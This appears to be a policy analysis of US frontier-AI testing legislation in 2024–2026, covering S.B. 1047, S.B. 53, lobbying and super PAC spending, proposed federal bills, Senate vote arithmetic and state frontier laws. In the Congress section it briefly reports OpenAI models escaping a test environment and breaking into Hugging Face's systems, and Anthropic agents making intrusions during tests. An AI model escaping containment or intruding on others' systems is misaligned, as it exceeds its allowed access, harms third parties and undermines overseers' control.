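In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced S.B. 1047, the first American bill that came close to banning the release of dangerous frontier models. Its final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

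The developer would also have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely, and an annual outside audit from 2026. It would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. Developers would have made the first judgement about a model's safety themselves, without a government tester examining it or approving its release, and could have been sued if they got it wrong.

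OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the California Chamber of Commerce. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Meta warned that the bill would endanger the open-source models that small businesses rely on and would depend on standards that did not yet exist. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in California's congressional delegation also opposed it.

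Supporters of the bill included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Musk, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which co-sponsored it. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some whose employers were lobbying against the bill, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it.

Anthropic's position fell between support and opposition. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, chiefly so that the state would penalize companies for causing harm rather than for taking inadequate precautions beforehand. In August Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not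 certain. The amendments did not win over OpenAI, Google, Meta or the investors.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Besides worrying about smaller models, he objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to the model's most basic functions. He agreed, though, that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

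The size threshold probably wasn't the deciding problem, because a year later Newsom signed S.B. 53, which also begins at 10^26 operations. S.B. 53 requires developers to publish safety plans, but it omits the rejected bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audit. Newsom may also have been more confident about the subject by then, because he had received a report from an expert group he appointed. Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 but wanted developers to disclose more about their tests. Lehane now lists it among the laws OpenAI has supported.

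### The summer of 2026

Many Silicon Valley donors backed Trump in 2024 expecting him to leave AI alone. For more than a year he largely did, and he also tried to stop states from regulating it, so the interventions of June 2026 came as a shock.

Within a day of OpenAI's restricted preview, Politico reported that executives at frontier AI companies considered this case-by-case approach more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Constantin (2026) relayed the story in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, under a headline that described the industry as "begging for rules". The comparison is plausible because Biden's order never threatened to take a product off the market.

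A former technology adviser to Biden told Politico that the administration had produced an almost complete moratorium on new releases that would soon hurt companies' revenue. This was too pessimistic, since Fable and GPT-5.6 were both publicly available within two weeks. The episode is good evidence that executives dislike unpredictable government power, but not that they had come to like regulation. The people complaining also had products at stake that week, and most spoke anonymously.

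Some of the change outlasted the emergency. OpenAI called for mandatory rules in September, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported similar warnings across the industry while Washington hesitated. But by early October, after Trump had hosted technology executives and unveiled the voluntary safety pact, investors and founders in San Francisco were celebrating the absence of regulation. Most of them ran or funded companies that had never faced a government review. Industry leaders were also preparing for a Democratic Congress, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026), so they had a reason to seek a deal while they could still influence its terms.

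### What the election money bought

Technology companies lobbied heavily before the election campaign began. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry. The next highest totals among technology firms were $17.9 million for Amazon and $13.1 million for Alphabet, Google's parent. These totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, so they don't show how much was spent on AI testing.

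The campaign money came mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but not give directly to candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. It claimed that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. Filings show less, partly because affiliated nonprofits don't have to disclose their donors. By 31 March 2026 the main committee had reported raising $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Four people gave $75 million of that: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, with $12.5 million each. Their donations are weak evidence of the views of the AI industry, or even of OpenAI.

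Public First, its rival, wants stronger safeguards. It received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and that the company has also given millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Meta put another $65 million into two committees of its own, one for each party. The anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed Meta's $45 million fund for state races as still dormant.

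Altogether, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These are some of the larger or more revealing contests:

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
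| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Texas 8th, Republican primary | Leading the Future: $500,000 for Jessica Steinmann | Steinmann won |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout won the nomination but lost the seat |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
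| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques won the nomination but lost the seat |

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a lower figure for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million, and Sledge puts the New York total at $21.3 million, slightly less than the two amounts above. Under either set of figures, neither network could reliably win a contested seat by spending money.

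The New York race comes closest to a vote on frontier regulation, because Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a law that OpenAI says it supported. Leading the Future helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First lost despite outspending its opponents by almost two to one. Both networks became more cautious afterwards, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

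*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger about data centres shaped several key races. In South Carolina, for example, the winner called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The results are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of testing. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, the Leading the Future network still has just over $20 million, and the $8 million it spent against Bores could make legislators wary of it even if they keep their seats.

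### Which concessions have moved companies

Limiting the consequences of a bad test result has persuaded more companies than any other concession. Wiener's amendments won Anthropic's qualified support for S.B. 1047, and removing the release bar and audit made S.B. 53 acceptable to OpenAI too. OpenAI's own federal proposal would similarly make testing compulsory, with a deadline, but let developers decide whether to release their models. Each of these concessions also removes part of what a testing law is meant to achieve.

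Shorter reviews win support from some of the industry, but not all of it. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the version of Trump's order with a 30-day window, while some industry officials had wanted 14 days. By the estimate above, shortening the review from 90 days to 30 would cut the cost of delay by two-thirds. A fixed deadline, with enough staff to meet it, would make reviews more predictable for companies without weakening the test.

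Exempting small developers has reduced opposition less than supporters might expect. The RAISE Act applies its main duties only to large developers, but Leading the Future still made the act's co-author its biggest target. Investors may fear that the exemption will be narrowed, or that any frontier law will slow development of the models their companies build on. Making a scheme voluntary hasn't satisfied every opponent either. Some fought Trump's draft order in May because they thought it would become compulsory.

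OpenAI has not yet agreed to let the government block a release, whatever concessions it was offered. However, OpenAI's Lehane wrote in September that governments should set shared standards for when AI development should "slow or stop", and those would be hard to enforce against an unwilling company without some similar power. Anthropic accepts a government power to block releases if officials have to follow strict procedures and answer to a court.

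## Getting a testing law through Congress

Senators from both parties proposed mandatory testing of powerful AI models in 2024 and again in 2025, but neither bill had come to a vote before the incidents of 2026, which led to more bills and more sponsors. The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. A testing law will still need a few Republican votes in the Senate, and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

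### What moved lawmakers in 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to back a federal AI bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. According to the Institute for Law & AI, she wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, had motivated her. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his executive order, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

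In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

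On the same day, 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes the seven weeks this took as fast for Congress on any subject. The OpenAI escape can't explain that speed by itself, since the bill grew out of the June draft, but it gave the sponsors an obvious example to cite.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office presents another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can do the research that produces their successors.

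By September, Anthropic had also confirmed intrusions by its agents during tests, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that they feared their own products could threaten humanity's existence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took the opportunity to ask congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old testing bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

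The following day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. The groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits of AI models. They called this the minimum they would expect of a federal law.

Congress did not vote on a testing law before the elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and complained that the industry's leaders were asking for regulation that could bankrupt them. Congress had still not reached a consensus because of the president's opposition, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront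 a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The incidents made lawmakers more willing to sponsor AI bills, but many of those bills don't deal with capability testing. A kill switch is used after a model has started causing trouble, and monitoring self-improvement addresses what companies do with models internally. A legislator alarmed by the Hugging Face intrusion could reasonably vote for either measure and still oppose a 30-day test before release, because the test wouldn't have prevented the intrusion.

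### What the polls measure

Public support for AI rules looks overwhelming. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported these figures without the sample size or interview dates, but even with only 500 respondents, the margin of sampling error on 91% would be about 2.5 percentage points.

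The wording is a bigger problem because "safety guardrails" could mean compulsory testing of AI models for weapons capabilities, parental controls, or the voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September. People who wanted any of these would probably have said yes, so the poll can't show how many people want the government to test models before release, how long a delay they would accept, or whether the subject would change their vote.

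A pollster could instead ask, "Should the government be able to hold back a new AI model for 30 days to check whether it could help someone build a weapon, even if Chinese companies face no such delay?" Support would probably fall because the question mentions a downside, but senators could learn more from 60% support on that question than from 91% support for guardrails.

Hashim and colleagues mention that *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, also commissioned a poll, which found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. That suggests some support for binding limits. However, a test that always finished within a month would do little to slow AI development, so some of these voters might find it too weak.

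The election results are even harder to interpret. Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country, but voters had several separate complaints about it. In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, mentions entry-level jobs, energy bills and data centres' water use before catastrophic risks (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). A senator who won by promising cheaper electricity may feel little pressure to pass a testing law.

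### The main bills

Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table compares six versions of a frontier testing or assessment law.

| Bill | What it requires before release | Who tests or checks | Power over release | Sponsors | Status and start |
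|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | A government-designed evaluation of weapons and cyber risks | Developer runs it; a new Commerce Department office may review the results | Veto after a review of up to 90 days | Romney and Moran of Kansas (R), Reed and Hassan (D), King (independent) | Introduced 19 December 2024 and died with that Congress; rules due a year after enactment |
| Hawley-Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Government testing of models above a compute threshold | Energy Department | No release until the developer submits the model | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced in September 2025; sponsors still seeking a vote a year later |
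| FRONTIER Act, July text, H.R. 9925 | Developer's own risk assessment | Licensed private verifiers check the largest developers' safeguards | Developer decides under its published framework; verifiers prescribe corrective action | Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin (R), Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam (D) | Introduced 23 July 2026; main rules due in 180 days, first audits after a year |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Government may block a dangerous model | Trahan (D) | Pending in December 2026 |
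| MONITOR Act | Evaluation and government approval | Independent verifiers | Licence | Schiff (D) | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing against government standards, before internal use as well as release | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary may block a model | Jacobs and Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Draft; emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

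The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616, 2024) shows how a government veto over model releases could work. A new Commerce Department office would have designed a test for each developer to run on its own model. The office could then have chosen to review the results within 90 days. It would have compared the model's risks with a baseline of what a person could do without access to such a model, and could have forbidden release if the developer hadn't done enough to reduce those risks.

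The office would have had to notify the developer of a ban within five days of completing its review and explain the decision, though the bill set no deadline for the explanation. The developer could then have asked for a new review or appealed to the commerce secretary, who would have had another 90 days to decide. A review and an appeal could together have taken 185 days. The large laboratory from the earlier examples, which releases a model every 73 days, would have had two newer models ready by then. The department that imposed the ban would also have decided the appeal, which would worry a company that had fallen out with the administration.

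Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which comes closest to a plain testing mandate, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an evaluation programme that every developer above the threshold would have to join before putting its model on the market.

The July FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026) relies much more on private organisations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the sponsors' summary, describes the Commerce Department's rulemaking power under the bill as "narrow". A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified later proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, even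 though they would depend on a handful of large clients.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The revised version adds a power to block models. Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, isn't currently a formal sponsor of that version, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

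In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff argued in September for putting "truly independent monitors" inside the companies (Schiff, 2026). His MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would rely on independent verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators in the companies. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three bills pending in December. It would let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' abilities within set limits and to maintain meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

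That breadth could cost SAFE votes. A senator who wants models tested for biological weapons may not want the government setting the speed of AI research. The sponsors are still collecting comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They could move those provisions to a separate bill.

### From advice to a licence

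The bills and proposals differ most in what officials could do if a model broke into the practice hospital network on day 20 of a 30-day review.

If the testers could only give advice, they would tell the developer what they had found, and the developer could still release the model on schedule. An advisory power is the easiest to defend to Republicans who dislike regulation, and OpenAI supports a version of it. But it would lose the support of the groups that signed the September letter, because they want the government to set binding standards.

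With a mandatory waiting period, the developer would have to hold the model until day 30 but could release it on day 31. Officials would gain ten days to warn hospitals and persuade the company to fix the problem. A waiting period might win over legislators who want more than advice but don't trust a regulator with a veto.

Khan identifies liability for severe harm as the backstop in OpenAI's proposal, which also sets a time limit. If a developer released a model on day 31 and a criminal then used it against a hospital, the victims' lawyers would want the test report. Fear of that lawsuit might stop the release without a government order. The SAFE AI Act would go further and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability appeals to people who prefer courts to regulators, but companies would probably fight it as hard as they would fight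 a government veto.

A veto would let officials forbid the release, as long as they made a decision and gave reasons. Two Republicans accepted this in S. 5616, though the bill limited the evaluation to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A veto also creates a problem for Democrats, because Trump's commerce secretary would hold it until January 2029. The current secretary, Howard Lutnick, took Anthropic's newest models off the market with a letter. Some Democrats may insist on quick access to a judge before they give his department more power.

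A licensing requirement would keep a model off the market until officials approved it, giving the public the most protection from untested models. But the MONITOR Act has no Republican sponsor, and Trump's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Hashim and colleagues argue that the bill would in effect formalise what his administration already does. Even if they are right, the White House denies doing it and would have to drop that denial to support the bill.

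The standard for using a power can matter as much as the power itself. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that cost $100 billion. The expected harm would be $1 billion, so the model would pass easily. The same model could have failed under S. 5616, which required only that the developer sufficiently reduce the danger, regardless of the model's benefits.

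Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, would give the government a power that is weaker than it sounds. The government could block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

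Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. That could happen if a court decided Congress meant the new procedure to replace improvised tools such as export-control letters. This would benefit a company that had just lost two products to such a letter, and legislators who consider the letters an abuse might also welcome it.

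### The votes after January

Democrats won the Senate in November by taking several Republican-held states, CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026) reported. Alaska later brought their total to 56 seats, according to Outside the Beltway's *Democrats Win 56 Senate Seats* (2026). That total includes two independents who vote with them. In the House, they had between 260 and 262 seats as of 5 December, with a few results outstanding.

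Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house. If everyone votes and every Democrat supports the bill, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats and allies | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 of 173–175 |
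| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

Passing the law in the House should be manageable, since Democrats could lose the votes of more than 40 of their own members and still win. The Senate is harder. Overriding a veto there would require votes from a quarter of the Republicans, compared with about a sixth in the House.

Democrats would need only four Republican senators to end debate on a new testing bill. Hawley has already sponsored compulsory testing, and Jerry Moran of Kansas, who co-sponsored S. 5616, has two years left in his term. If both supported the bill, Democrats would need two more Republicans to end debate but nine more to override a veto.

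But these figures assume that all 56 Democrats and independents vote for the bill. According to *The New Shape of the Senate* (Kondik, 2026), from January the party will hold 18 seats in states that Trump won in 2024, including one in Mississippi, which he won by more than 20 points. If six of those 18 senators opposed the bill, supporters would need ten Republicans to end debate and 17 to override a veto. A bill that the whole party supports may therefore be more useful than a stronger one that gains two more Republicans but loses three Democrats.

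Six House Republicans have backed a relevant bill. Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, Celeste Maloy supports SAFE, and Nathaniel Moran sponsored the kill-switch bill. Mike Lawler of New York sponsored the American AI Security Act with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. Even if all six return in January and vote to override a veto, supporters would need at least 22 more.

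Democrats could change the Senate's rules by a simple majority so that 51 votes are enough to end debate. They would then no longer need four Republicans, but Trump could still veto the bill. They could also use the special procedure for budget bills, which avoids the 60-vote requirement. A budget bill could fund testing, but the Senate's rules would probably exclude a testing requirement for private companies because its main effect isn't on the budget.

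Solender notes that Congress still passes large bipartisan laws after a crisis. In 2021 and 2022 it passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion semiconductor and research law, and the first major gun safety law in decades. These precedents are encouraging for winning the votes of four Republican senators, but President Biden wanted to sign all three laws, so they offer little evidence about whether Congress would override a president who opposed the bill.

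### Committees and the Senate leader

A bill's choice of testing agency also affects which committees want to control the bill. The House Science Committee has advanced a bill to write CAISI into law. The Senate sent S. 5616 to its Commerce Committee. The Hawley-Blumenthal plan gives the work to the Energy Department, and the kill-switch bill gives power to Homeland Security. A larger role for the NSA would interest the armed services and intelligence committees. Committee members usually prefer an agency they oversee, and a bill that several committees share can stall in any of them.

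Some Democrats want a new committee to coordinate the work. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee on AI in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Lieu privately suggested one for the House. Hickenlooper joined them in November and wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He asked for a first-day plan that included third-party evaluation and measures against cyber and biological risks.

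By then, Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A select committee could give a few senators and their staff time to learn a difficult subject. Hickenlooper imagined it complementing the existing committees. If it could only hold hearings and issue a report, those committees would still have to write the law, and some might wait for the report before starting. If it could also send bills to the floor, their leaders would have a reason to oppose creating it.

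The Senate majority leader can do more to speed up a bill, because the leader largely decides what the Senate debates. Ending debate on a contested bill can take a week or more of floor time. A leader is unlikely to spend that time on a bill Trump is certain to veto, unless the party wants to force Republicans to vote against it before the 2028 election.

Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, are founding a caucus for small AI businesses that wants to start work on a federal framework. The caucus could help sponsors of a testing bill find Republican votes, but its members will probably ask for exemptions in return.

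Every bill that hasn't become law expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but they have to start the committee process again. That makes it a natural time for Trahan and Obernolte to agree on a new version.

### The annual defence bill

A testing law might avoid much of this by being added to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and its leaders often attach unrelated measures that would be hard to get floor time for on their own. A testing requirement would fit better than many of these, since its purpose is to find out whether AI can help people with weapons and cyberattacks.

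The main advantage of putting a testing requirement in the defence bill is that a president would have to veto the whole bill to stop it. Trump has vetoed a defence bill once, in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. The House voted 322 to 87 to override him and the Senate 81 to 13. It was the only one of his ten first-term vetoes that Congress overrode. Republicans were willing to oppose him to save the defence bill, but they might not do so for an AI bill alone.

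The drawback of using the defence bill is that a few senior members negotiate the final text, usually late in the year, and can drop a disputed provision without a public vote. They are more likely to keep a short requirement than a new regulator. The armed services committees might also prefer to put the NSA in charge, which would suit the cyber tests better than the biological ones. The bill authorises programmes but doesn't fund them, so Congress would have to provide money for the testers separately.

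Opponents of mandatory testing can also use the defence bill. Negotiators could agree to a weak testing requirement in exchange for overriding state AI laws, and members of Congress would then have to accept that deal or vote against the whole defence bill.

### What an 18-month delay would mean

The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, they would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before he left office. If it passed in a defence bill in December 2027, they would begin around June 2029 under a new president.

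At the earlier rate of 24 frontier models a year, developers would release about 36 during those 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. In the meantime, the secretary could order a halt but might not know when one was needed, because the mandatory tests wouldn't have started. Officials would have to rely on voluntary reviews, company reports and the press.

Part of the delay is reasonable because CAISI would need to hire people, write standards and agree on testing arrangements with each company. But the July FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days for their main rules, and S. 5616 would have allowed a year. Congress could also phase in the requirements, with developers notifying the government and providing access within 90 days. CAISI could begin with the tests it already has and add the harder standards later. The early results would help officials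 write those standards.

The delay might still help SAFE pass. Companies would have time to prepare, and Democrats might worry less about giving Trump's commerce secretary routine control over releases. The immediate emergency power is the part most likely to trouble them.

### The shortest path

A modest version of the FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of passing before 2029. It would require the largest developers to give government testers a new model for up to 30 days. The testers would check only for cyber and weapons risks and report their findings to the developer and to Congress. The developer would then decide whether to release the model. Obernolte has worked with Trahan on a similar structure, although their July text relied on private verifiers rather than this government test.

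Such a bill could plausibly win four Republican senators. Trump might sign it because it resembles his own framework and gives the government no new veto. He could present it as protection against rivals that ignored his voluntary system. If he didn't want it, negotiators could attach it to the defence bill and bet that he wouldn't veto the whole package over a month of testing. Republicans may also ask for limits on state laws in return, which could become the biggest concession.

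However, after winning 56 Senate seats and around 260 House seats, many Democrats will see no reason to pass a law that lets a company release a model the testers consider dangerous. The groups behind the September letter would probably tell them to hold out for a stronger one. Hashim worried that a weak law could prevent stronger regulation later, a serious concern because Congress rarely returns to a difficult subject soon after legislating on it.

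A stronger bill might also be easier for the administration to accept than its public statements suggest. VandeHei reported that officials had already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. A temporary power to block a release would give that practice a firmer legal basis, and Anthropic already accepts the principle. If a model released after a voluntary review contributed to a deadly attack, the number of supportive Republican senators might easily grow from four to 11.

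Democrats could instead wait for a president who wants to sign a testing law. Kondik thinks Republicans may need several elections to win back the Senate, so Democrats could still have a majority there in 2029. But at 24 a year, developers would release about 48 more models before then, and no federal law would require them to submit any for testing.

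## State laws and whether federal law should override them

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, while Congress has not. Many Republicans and companies want any federal law to override these state laws (pre-emption), while many Democrats and safety groups won't give them up for a weaker federal rule. This dispute has largely decided who will sponsor a federal bill, though it has little to do with how to test a model. In August, an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) warned that lawmakers might let it hold up frontier rules that had support in both parties. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

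### What the three state laws require

The three laws use the same template, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) traces to California's S.B. 53. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. The table compares these laws with the federal draft of June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum is the source for most of the deadlines and penalties, and Latham & Watkins is the source for the Illinois dates.

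| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly audit of compliance |
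| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Discussion draft only | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day | Audit every six months by a licensed firm |

None of the three state laws requires a developer to let an outsider test a model before release. California's law doesn't guarantee a useful framework, either. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones, general description of its safety practices, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

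Illinois goes further. From 2028, developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). This audit still falls well short of a capability test, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, even if the tests in that framework are weak.

The Illinois act also sets few criteria for a good audit. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have "demonstrated competence", but hardly any accepted standards exist for frontier AI, and the act gives no agency explicit power to write them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by causing them as little trouble as possible.

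Even so, the laws reach well beyond the three states. Anyone can read a framework that a company publishes for California, and few companies would abandon all three markets to avoid writing one. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the states have created "essentially a national framework" without federal action.

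### Whether a state could run the tests

A state could probably run a decent cyber test. The practice networks don't have to contain secrets, and money isn't the main obstacle. Bullock argues that the federal government has orders of magnitude more regulatory capacity than any state. That is true of the government as a whole but not of its testing centre, CAISI, whose $10 million budget California could easily match. But California would have the same trouble as CAISI in hiring people away from the AI laboratories.

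Chemical and biological tests are harder, because a state could use unclassified question sets but wouldn't know which answers matter most to a real weapons programme. A state probably couldn't test AI models for nuclear weapons capabilities. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for some state officials, so a governor's security adviser might get a briefing, but a state can't declassify test questions or make a federal agency share them. Lawrence Livermore, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories, is in California but works for the federal Energy Department.

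Separate state tests would also multiply the risks and delays that companies complain about. Three states might each want a version of the model with weakened safeguards, giving thieves more places to steal it from. If the states tested one after another and each took 30 days, the developer would wait 90 days, as long as the federal review that Trump rejected in May.

A state could avoid some of these problems by forbidding large developers to sell a new model there until they had offered it to CAISI for testing, though none of the three laws includes such a rule. The rule would make the voluntary federal programme nearly compulsory without requiring the state to handle any secrets. But the federal government could defeat it by telling CAISI to turn models away, and the state might learn nothing about the results.

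### From a moratorium to a bargain

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws without offering much in return. In 2025 they added a ten-year moratorium to a large budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models or systems. Its supporters shortened it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

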